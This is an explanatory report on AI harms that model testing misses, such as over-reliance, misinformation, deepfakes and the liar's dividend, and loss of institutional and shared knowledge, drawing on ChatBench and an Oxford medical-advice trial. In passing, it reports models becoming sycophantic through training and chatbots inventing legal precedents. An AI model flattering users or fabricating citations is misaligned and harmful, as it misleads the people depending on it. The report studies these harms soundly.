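# Misinformation, Over-Reliance and Loss of Institutional Trust: AI Harms That Testing the Model Does Not Find

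## What tests of an AI model leave out

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) come from defects in the system, and others come from what people and institutions do with its output. Before release, developers test the model for defects by counting its right answers, checking that it refuses dangerous requests and having people try to trick it. Most of these tests do not involve the people who will later depend on the model, so they can miss harms that arise in use. For example, people may accept wrong AI answers, false content made with AI may spread, and the public may lose trust in news organisations, courts, science and government.

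A model can pass a test while its user ends up wrong. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers commonly use to grade language models. One of them, roughly, is to find which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each question 50 times. They also gave the questions to paid online workers, who could chat with the model before answering and earned ten cents for each correct answer. In more than 300 conversations, people working with GPT-4o gave wrong answers to questions that the model alone had answered correctly all 50 times.

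In 36% of those failed conversations, the model gave the right answer but the person submitted a different one. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. In the benchmark, the model had received the full question with all four options, but in 69% of the failures the person's first real message was not a close rephrasing of the question. A common problem was that people asked a related but vaguer question that left out a fact the model needed. Across all the questions, the model's accuracy alone correlated only weakly with the accuracy of people using it. The correlation was about 0.45, and Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if the two were the same thing. A trial at Oxford found a similar gap with medical advice.

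People still did better on average with the AI than without it. When they answered first alone and then with its help, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data and estimated an average gain of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found that none of the 667 participants could credibly be expected to do worse with the AI. They also looked at an older experiment in which people saw a fixed AI recommendation and could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people working alone. The effect of a wrong answer therefore depends on how people interact with the AI, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

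### Technical assurance and sociotechnical harm

Technical assurance is evidence that an AI system meets its specification, based on tests of the system itself. Much of it comes from benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), red-teaming (people or programs attacking the model to draw out bad behaviour) and audits of its outputs. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a Google DeepMind paper, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) also include inspections of training data, checks on the filters that block harmful output, and tests of how much performance drops when the language or subject changes.

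Developers and regulators use results from model tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). The same paper treats studies that give people an AI's help and measure what changes as a separate kind of work. That division is reasonable as long as someone also does those studies.

A sociotechnical system is one in which the technology needs both people and machines to work as intended. Weidinger and colleagues take the idea from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials used to examine each component of a plant separately, work out how it could fail, and treat the sum of the results as the safety of the whole. This method suits constrained processes but fails where software and people interact freely, because the interaction itself can cause accidents. A sociotechnical harm is therefore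 one that depends on how people and institutions use a system, so examining the system alone cannot reveal it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that AI researchers often use "sociotechnical" more loosely. The stricter sense matters for testing because it makes validity and fairness properties of the people and machine together, not of the model alone.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues sort safety evaluations into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For a chatbot that sometimes makes false statements, a capability evaluation measures how often it makes them. A human interaction evaluation measures whether people believe them, which may depend on who is asking, for what purpose, and whether the product labels its content as machine-made. A systemic impact evaluation examines whether large amounts of false content damage public knowledge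 or trust in shared media, taking into account the fact-checkers and authoritative sources that exist to counter it. A high error rate in a capability test is a warning of harm but does not establish it, because people may not believe the false statements.

Researchers can study capability, interaction and systemic effects at the same time, and these layers overlap. Red-teaming tests the model but also shows how hard it would be for a malicious person to misuse it. Some effects are too small to detect in one person's use and become visible only across a population. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) consider model developers best placed to test capability. They look to application developers and public authorities for evidence on interaction, and mainly to outside bodies for evidence on systemic effects.

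The DeepMind group also counted the safety evaluations that existed in October 2023 and found that 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Those figures are now three years old, and they cover only methods already applied to a generative AI system that the group's members and reviewers knew of. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, systematic search up to December 2023, which covered more than 200 evaluations. It found the same shortage of work on people and society, though the shortage was less severe for economic and environmental harms.

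Later surveys categorize the field differently, so they can't directly update these percentages. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covered 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, but excluded effects on people and society, including trust. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It found that company research was increasingly concentrated on work before release, with gaps on misinformation and on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This suggests that the imbalance lasted into 2025, but does not show how large it was.

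### Harms that build up over repeated use

Most safety tests give a model one prompt and score its reply. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that some harms cannot be found in any single reply. Their example is a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a safety check, but the conversations could gradually change how the student makes decisions and how much the student relies on the companion. Similarly, one slightly biased answer has little effect, but a manager who keeps reading such answers may start to hire differently. Single-turn tests also miss behaviour that appears later in a conversation. For example, models that express human-like desires sometimes do so only after a few turns.

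Critics have two other complaints. The first is that researchers or crowdworkers write the test prompts, so the test in effect represents one standard user, while real users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models adjust their replies accordingly. The second is that a test can show that a reply contains manipulative language but not that it influenced anyone, which requires measuring people's beliefs, decisions or dependence. The complaint about one-time testing is fairly widespread. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reports it from a review of about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks.

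Ibrahim and colleagues want models to be evaluated through interaction, but each way of doing this has drawbacks. Logs of real conversations are realistic, but companies keep them private, and they are weak evidence about causes. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause but are expensive and artificial. Simulated users are cheap and can be used where testing real people would be unethical, but they can make the model look better than it is. When Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of the user, it made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well real people would do, until they trained it on real conversations.

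### Why measure over-reliance as routine

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or using AI for a task beyond its competence. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right, as happened in the 36% of failed conversations where GPT-4o had supplied the correct answer. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. Over-reliance may be accompanied in the long run by deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after a period of working with automation.

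In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring over-reliance should become a central part of developing and deploying language models, partly because existing measures don't suit them well. In the classic experiment, a person answers a question, sees the machine's advice and answers again, and the researcher counts how often the answer changes. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which separately measure how often people take right advice and resist wrong advice, depend on this kind of set-up. A conversation has no single point at which a person takes or rejects advice. A reply may be half right, and a person may reject its conclusion but absorb its framing of the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues prefer to plant errors in the output and see how often people catch them, record whether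 users open the sources, and compare a user's draft with the final text.

The paper also argues for measuring these harms now because deskilling is slow, and much of the damage would happen before enough cases accumulated to prove it. It adds that regulators cannot enforce a limit on something nobody can measure. The paper acknowledges that evidence of harm is thin and consists largely of isolated cases, which it attributes partly to the lack of good measures. That is a sound reason to start measuring, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The paper's tally of 1,339 reported AI incidents doesn't show this either. Over-reliance accounts for a sustained share of them over the past decade, but a database of incidents leaves out all the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

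### How one harm leads to another

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether deliberate or not. Deliberate misinformation is called disinformation. The damage misinformation does depends partly on truth discernment, which is how much more people believe true items than false ones. Institutional trust is people's willingness to accept what a body such as a court, newsroom or agency says or decides without checking it themselves.

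These harms can lead to one another. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, receives invented ones and files them unchecked. The lawyer has over-relied on the AI, and the brief now contains misinformation under a law firm's name, so readers have more reason to believe it than they would an anonymous post. When the judge discovers the error, the firm loses trust, and the court may too if it had already acted on the brief. The first steps have happened in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a court brief that included six non-existent cases. Rauh and colleagues give an example in which the falsehood came from outside the institutions that spread it. An AI-generated image led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon that had not happened, and the US stock market briefly dropped.

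Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, trace similar cascades through medicine, journalism and defence. They warn that a remedy for one problem can worsen another. For example, detailed explanations meant to make an AI's advice transparent can overload a busy doctor and so strengthen automation bias. They built their model from other people's findings and offer it for later testing. Each step in such a cascade needs its own evidence, especially the last, from an exposed error to a lasting loss of trust. Trust can also fall when no institution has made a mistake, because people can dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake when convincing fakes exist. This benefit is called the liar's dividend.

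### Trust and trustworthiness

A fall in trust is sometimes justified. Trust is a person's attitude toward something they rely on, and it may not match how trustworthy that thing is. Trustworthiness depends on facts such as whether a newspaper checks its stories, whether a court weighs evidence fairly, or whether a chatbot is usually right about the subject in hand. If a news site fills up with invented stories, its readers are right to stop believing it. The harm comes when they go on believing the site, or when it makes them doubt everything and they stop believing a careful newspaper too.

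Ahmed and colleagues similarly use "trust miscalibration" to describe a person relying on an AI system more or less than its abilities warrant. People can also rely on a system without trusting it much. Ibrahim and colleagues note that someone short of time may use an answer they have little faith in. This makes the evidence harder to interpret. A survey that finds falling trust in the press cannot show on its own whether readers are worse off, because that depends on how accurate the press is. A campaign to raise trust in an AI system would do harm if the system were bad at its job.

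### How much a better model would fix

A fair objection to separating defects in the model from harms in its use is that a better model would reduce both. GPT-4o failed to supply the right answer in 64% of the failed conversations described above, and a model that asked for the missing fact would presumably have succeeded in some of them. Training also causes part of the problem. Human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and training on such ratings can amplify sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest changing the training so that models convey their uncertainty accurately.

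Tests of models are also starting to cover how a model treats its user. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) scored this for ten models across 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Scores were lowest for learning and skill development, at 45.9% and 16.3% respectively, which is relevant to deskilling. But a language model played the user and another scored the result, so the benchmark measures behaviour that might harm a person without observing its effect on real people. Such tests become more informative once experiments on people have linked a pattern in the replies to a real effect. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues accept that developers could then test for the pattern alone.

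A model that makes fewer errors can still mislead people more often, because people may check less as a model improves, and the errors that remain are harder to spot among convincing answers. Suppose a model errs in 10% of its answers and users catch half of the errors, so 5% of its answers mislead someone. If a better model errs in 6% of its answers and users stop checking, 6% of its answers mislead someone. If users still caught half of the errors, only 3% would. The model improves by the same amount in both cases, so only a study of its users can show which one occurred.

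## Why accurate systems can still mislead people and institutions

The idea that people check a machine less as it gets better is older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) applied it to industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could because they considered human operators unreliable. The operators still had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed, and Bainbridge argued that good automation makes both jobs harder.

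Monitoring an automated system is hard because so little happens. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Plants tried making operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, though somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators also lose skills they don't practice, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when they have to take over, usually in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

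Even a trained plant operator cannot check each of the computer's decisions as it happens, because the plant installed the computer to decide faster than the operator and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Someone reading a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position, and a wrong answer looks acceptable when it is fluent.

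Researchers now use "complacency" to mean the drop in checking that follows a long run of good performance. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review built on case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Neither work measures how quickly attention falls as errors become rarer, which matters most here. The comparison with AI is also loose, because Bainbridge's operators watched a process that ran without them, while a person who asks a chatbot a question at least intends to read the reply. People can also check too much. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

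### Errors that survive review

A more accurate model can let more errors through if its reviewers become complacent. The rate of errors that get through is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 documents and makes a serious error in 10% of them. Reviewers catch 80% of the 100 errors, so 20 get through, or 2.0% of the documents. A better model makes serious errors in 3% of the documents, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 20% of them. Of the 30 errors, 24 get through, or 2.4% of the documents.

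The better model still reduces the total number of missed errors if the share that reviewers miss grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. In this example, the error rate fell by a factor of 3.3, but the share missed rose by a factor of 4, from 20% to 80%. The better model would have reduced the total if reviewers had caught more than a third of the remaining errors. A model that errs in fewer than 2% of documents would result in fewer missed errors than the old arrangement even if reviewers became so complacent that they stopped reading its drafts.

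Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less careful. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and reviewers catch every obvious error and no subtle one. If a better model removes 70 of the obvious errors, equally attentive reviewers will catch 10 of the remaining 30. Their catch rate drops from 80% to 33%, but 20 errors get through in both cases. To show complacency, a study has to compare how often reviewers catch the same kind of error at different error rates.

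This simple formula counts all errors as equally serious and ignores reviewers who change correct output to something wrong. The catch rates above are invented, and real ones have to come from experiments.

### The cost of checking

People may also stop checking for good reasons. A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the check. If verifying a citation takes $20 of a lawyer's time and a false one would cost the lawyer $400, checking is worthwhile only when more than 5% of citations are false. But the client, the other side and the court also lose when a false citation gets through. As error rates fall, a lawyer who bears only part of the loss will stop checking sooner than the others would want.

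Some kinds of work take far more effort to check than others. Software can look up whether a case cited in a legal brief exists, but somebody has to read the judgment to see whether it supports the argument. That reading takes about as long when the brief is right as when it is wrong.

When a mathematical proof is written in the language Lean, a computer can check every step, even if the proof is far too long for any person to review line by line. Unlike a human reviewer, the checker does not become less reliable after a million correct lines, and it rejects a proof with a gap however convincing the proof looks. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture they care about, but that is a far smaller job than reading the proof.

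With a checker like this, the AI's error rate matters much less, because wrong attempts use up computing time but don't mislead anyone. Few institutions can work this way, because whether a diagnosis, a news report or a brief is right depends on facts and judgements outside the text, and no program can yet settle all of those. For such cases, Bainbridge advised having the computer work by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even when that is less efficient.

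### What a recording proves

Checking information takes time for the public too. In *Seeing is not believing*, the philosopher Don Fallis points out that nobody can verify everything, so people need some sources they can simply trust. Video has been one of them. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that people trust video partly because a convincing fake used to take a lot of time and money to make. Deepfakes, which are recordings fabricated with machine learning, take much less of both.

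*Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) describes Fallis's account of the damage, which uses an analogy with snakes. Venomous coral snakes have distinctive colouring. Some harmless king snakes have nearly the same colouring, so where they are common, the pattern is a weaker sign of venom. Similarly, a recording is evidence that an event happened only to the extent that the recording would probably not exist if the event had not happened.

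Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a politician took a bribe. There is a 0.9 chance that a recording would surface if the bribe happened, and a 0.01 chance that a convincing fake would surface if it did not. After seeing a recording, the viewer should put the probability of the bribe at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If the chance of a fake rises to 0.30, the probability falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.30), or 0.75, because a recording is now only three times as likely to appear if the politician is guilty, down from 90 times.

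The result depends on that 0.30, and philosophers disagree about what should determine it. Harris argues that the threat depends on how likely it is that relevant, convincing fakes exist. Counting existing fakes is not enough, because a viewer could easily have been fooled by one that someone was about to release. The ability to make fakes is not enough either, because almost anyone can edit a photograph and we still learn from photographs. Harris's view explains why a video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician saying something bland. Both are equally easy to fake, but few people would bother to fake the second.

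The number may therefore be small for most videos. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) reply to Fallis that deepfakes may well make false alarms more likely while the overall threat stays negligible. The formula allows for this, since raising the chance of a fake from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers the viewer's confidence only from 0.99 to 0.97.

### The liar's dividend

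The liar's dividend follows from the same formula. Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term in *Deep Fakes*, a law review article. Suppose the politician in the example above did take the bribe and the recording is real. The viewer's confidence still falls from 0.99 to 0.75 when fakes become common, although the politician has faked nothing. If the politician's party would demand a resignation only if confidence were at least 0.9, the politician keeps the job.

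The size of the dividend depends on what the viewer believed beforehand. The table shows the results of the same formula for a supporter who thinks the bribe unlikely, an undecided viewer, and an opponent who already suspects it.

| Viewer | Belief before the recording | Belief after, if the chance of a fake is 0.01 | Belief after, if the chance of a fake is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
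| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Opponent | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.96 |

The recording brings all three close to agreement when fakes are rare. If fakes are common, the supporter still thinks the politician is probably innocent and the opponent is nearly certain of guilt, though neither has reasoned badly. The dividend is therefore largest among people who were already inclined to believe the denial.

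Guilty and innocent people would both deny taking a bribe, so a careful viewer should learn little from a denial. It may still work by reminding people that fakes exist, which makes them think a fake is more likely. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, Chesney and Citron warn that teaching the public about deepfakes can have the same side effect, preparing people to doubt genuine recordings. A later section covers experiments on whether politicians gain from such denials.

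Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that deepfakes could gradually make people less honest. Recordings sometimes expose a lie, as the White House tapes did to Richard Nixon in 1974, but Rini thinks they do more good by deterring lies, since anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. If liars can always answer that the film is fake, this deterrent weakens, and people have less reason to believe each other's word even when no recording is involved. A false accusation of fakery can also do damage. In late 2018, opponents of Ali Bongo, then president of Gabon, claimed that a video of him was machine-made. The video was probably genuine, but Rini reports that the claim contributed to a failed coup.

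People have known for decades that photographs can be faked, and public life has survived. Stalin's staff retouched them, and Photoshop made the job easy. Rini argues that deepfakes differ because video has been the check on photographs. When an odd picture circulates, journalists look for footage of the same moment, and they have nothing comparable to use once video is in doubt. Machine learning also lets a faker respond to a challenge quickly, for instance by producing a second video from another angle. These are reasonable grounds for expecting deepfakes to be worse than Photoshop, but Rini calls the predicted consequences speculative. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, questions both Rini's argument and Fallis's, arguing in part that whether people believe a fake depends on more than its technical quality.

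### Doubting all digital evidence

AI can now fabricate a whole setting for a false claim, including people who appear to confirm it and their conversations. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that as such material becomes common and hard to recognise, societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether. Only those who could afford verification would then have it, institutions would slow down, and it would be harder to hold anyone to account.

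The Bayesian account supports part of this claim. It is rational to give a recording less weight as fakes become more likely, but to give it no weight only if it would be just as likely to appear whether or not the event happened. In the bribery example, the chance of a fake would have to rise from 0.30 to 0.90. At 0.30, the recording should still raise an undecided viewer's probability that the event happened from 0.50 to 0.75, so ignoring it would be a mistake.

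People also judge a recording by who published it. Suppose a broadcaster's checks keep its chance of airing a fake at 0.01, while the chance for anonymous uploads rises to 0.30. If each has a 0.9 chance of showing a real event, the broadcaster's video still justifies a confidence of 0.99, but the anonymous one justifies only 0.75. When fakes were rare, both justified 0.99, so the broadcaster's checking became valuable to viewers only once fakes spread. On this reasoning, trusted sources could gain from the spread of deepfakes, and later experiments have tested whether they do. Ferrara also predicts that people will rely more on authenticated channels for critical information. The other predictions, which researchers could measure, are slower corrections, more time and staff spent on verification, and more strategic denials around major events.

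Relying on the source also has weaknesses. A broadcaster can be fooled, as outlets were when they reported an explosion at the Pentagon that never happened. Rini adds that if a recording is only as credible as the person who made it, it can no longer settle a dispute about whom to trust. This most hurts people without an established reputation. Bystanders' phone videos of police violence against Black Americans convinced people who would not have taken the witnesses' word for it.

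### Models of collective knowledge loss

A community can also lose the knowledge it needs to judge claims at all. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how accurate AI could cause this.

In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. When people make an effort to learn, they gain both. They find out about their own case and also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. They get no personal reward for that contribution, so they choose how hard to work only by what it does for their own case. The AI gives accurate advice on the case and nothing else. People then make less effort, and the shared stock shrinks, because general knowledge goes out of date unless someone renews it. The equation for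 the stock X in the next period is

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ·I·e) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If effort stops, X falls towards zero.

Whether a shrinking stock of general knowledge recovers depends mainly on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The critical value of this elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third. When little general knowledge is left, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people's actual effort only halves, so the stock recovers, but with an elasticity of 6 it falls to an eighth, which is too little, and the stock keeps shrinking.

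Above the critical value, the community's stock of knowledge has a tipping point. A stock that starts below it drifts to zero, and more accurate AI raises the tipping point. Once the AI passes a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses whatever the starting stock. Below the critical value there is no tipping point, but more accurate AI still reduces the stock. In both cases, under a technical condition about what people know to begin with, welfare first rises with the AI's accuracy and then falls. The AI's advice remains accurate even in a collapse, but it becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it.

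That last step is an assumption, since case-specific advice has no value on its own in the model. A patient who follows a correct prescription without understanding it seems to be a counterexample. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) raises two further objections. The first is that nobody has measured the elasticity, which probably differs between fields. Doctors and engineers keep learning because of licensing, liability and professional pride, whatever an AI can tell them. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise expect high professional standards to make effort less elastic.

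The other objection is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge in the basic model. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI-generated knowledge in an extension of the model, where the community can still fall into a low-knowledge state, but some knowledge survives. Robbins makes a separate criticism in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, noting that the model replaces each generation with an identical new one, so there are no older people alongside the young to pass on what they know.

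There is some evidence for the first link in the chain from less effort to worse shared knowledge to worse decisions. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But Kallel and El Louadi caution that programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis. Researchers have not observed the whole chain.

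The model implies a drastic policy, which the MIT Stone Center, the paper's publisher, describes as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any company or leading country would agree to make its AI worse. They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better, which always raises welfare in the model. A second model suggests that it matters how AI does the pooling. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improved learning, while replacing them with a single global system made people worse informed about at least one subject.

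## Experiments that test the same model alone and with its users

To measure how well a model's test scores predict its users' results, researchers give the same tasks to the model alone, to people using the model and to people working without it. In a large medical trial at Oxford, people using a model did far worse than the model did alone, so its test scores were a poor guide to their results.

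### The Oxford medical-advice trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine falling ill at home and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best response to each. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Four other doctors drew up the lists of relevant conditions used for marking.

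The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

When researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When people used the models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, and fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one. The success rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and by at least 34 more because people left it out of their final answer.

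| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | A relevant condition came up in the conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

The models' ranking also changed from one stage to the next. Llama 3 did best when tested alone. Relevant conditions came up most often in conversations with Command R+, but its users then listed the fewest.

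The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using AI, though this still implies that more than half of its answers did not name one. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next. People using the models chose the right response in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

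The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

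Most of this failure happened because the model lacked information or because people did not use a correct suggestion, rather than because they over-relied on the model. But the correct suggestions were hard to pick out. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Some of the wrong conditions in their answers presumably came from the model, but the trial doesn't show how many.

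Tests without human users would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

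The participants were not ill, and each earned £2.25. Someone with a real headache would have more at stake and might try harder. But participants had a doctor's description of the case, while real patients have to decide for themselves which symptoms matter. Doctors deal with this by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A model that relies on patients to volunteer the right facts skips much of this history-taking.

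### Why people gained more in ChatBench

AI helped people much more in ChatBench, the experiment with exam questions by Chang and colleagues, than in the Oxford study. One likely reason is that the Oxford control group could search the web, while people answering ChatBench questions without AI were supposed to have no help. The exam questions also came with four options, one of them correct, so people had less to describe and fewer answers to choose from.

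The model's own score was still a poor predictor of how well people did with it. The full dataset, including pilot runs, holds 7,336 conversations with two models. In only about a third of the main study's conversations, the person repeated the question, the model answered and the person submitted that answer, as a benchmark assumes. GPT-4o outscored the weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 25 percentage points when both worked alone. When people used them, the difference was 9 points, or 5 if people had first tried the question themselves. A company choosing between the two on benchmark scores would greatly overestimate how much more its staff would gain from the stronger one.

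Better tests of the model alone can close part of this gap. Chang and colleagues found that models' scores differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points when the models had to reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, and by 10 when they could answer freely. They also trained their simulated user on real conversations, which raised the correlation between its results with GPT-4o and those of real people from 0.41 to 0.63. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial were not trained this way.

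### How much weight people give the AI

Two later analyses of the ChatBench data examine what people did with the AI's answers. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,199 cases in which a person answered a question, received a definite recommendation from the AI and then answered again. People's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that a perfectly rational person would have.

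This weight is an exponent on the AI's odds. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a person favours the first at odds of 2 to 1, while the AI's evidence favours the second at 9 to 1. If the two sources are independent, the combined odds are 9 to 2 in favour of the AI's answer, so the person should switch. Kong and colleagues estimated the actual weight at 0.285. At that weight, the AI's odds of 9 to 1 count as only about 1.9 to 1 (9 to the power of 0.285). This is slightly less than the person's 2 to 1, so they keep their own answer.

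People underused GPT-4o in particular. When it disagreed with them, they took its answer 70% of the time, whereas a rule that always chose the answer more likely to be right would have taken it 92% of the time. Following that rule would have raised their accuracy with GPT-4o from 85.1% to 87.7%, so a large error in weighting lowered their accuracy fairly little. With Llama, the same rule would have made them slightly less accurate. The rule used only the person's stated confidence and the model's success rate on that question, while people could read the model's reasoning and spot mistakes.

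Kong and colleagues set a demanding standard for "rational". They calculated the strength of the AI's evidence from how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts, but a participant saw one conversation and could not know that figure. Some of the apparent under-reliance may therefore have been reasonable caution about an unfamiliar chatbot.

Kong and colleagues also show mathematically how AI can make people less accurate. If a person and an AI have both learned from the same textbook, their agreement adds little evidence, but the person may count it as independent confirmation. At the level of trust found in ChatBench, and if people ignored the overlap completely, AI could make them less accurate only if more than about 86% of its evidence duplicated theirs. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The danger may be greater in a profession where everyone, including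 the AI, relies on the same guidelines.

### Questions the AI gets wrong

In the other analysis, Riedl and Weidmann looked for synergy, meaning gains that come from the person and the AI working together rather than from either alone. In the ChatBench data, people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. An AI that fails a question in a test can still solve it in conversation. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that people answered correctly with a model's help, even though the model alone got them right in fewer than 10% of attempts. In nearly half of these conversations the model had given the right answer, apparently because the person's wording helped it.

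The losses that Riedl and Weidmann report on questions the AI got wrong come from a separate, older experiment in which people could not reply to the AI. Its 1,621 participants gained when the AI was right, but they achieved only 21–38% of the improvement possible if they had always known whose answer to choose. The contrast between the two experiments suggests that being able to question an AI protects people from its errors, but doesn't prove it, because the experiments also used different AI systems, tasks and participants.

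Even in ChatBench, people sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people using GPT-4o did this on 8.6% of questions and changed a wrong answer to a right one on 29%. In most of the changes from right to wrong, GPT-4o's advice was correct. People whose messages took account of what the AI knew did better with it, but not when they worked alone. This is only a correlation, and people who write clear prompts may get better answers for that reason.

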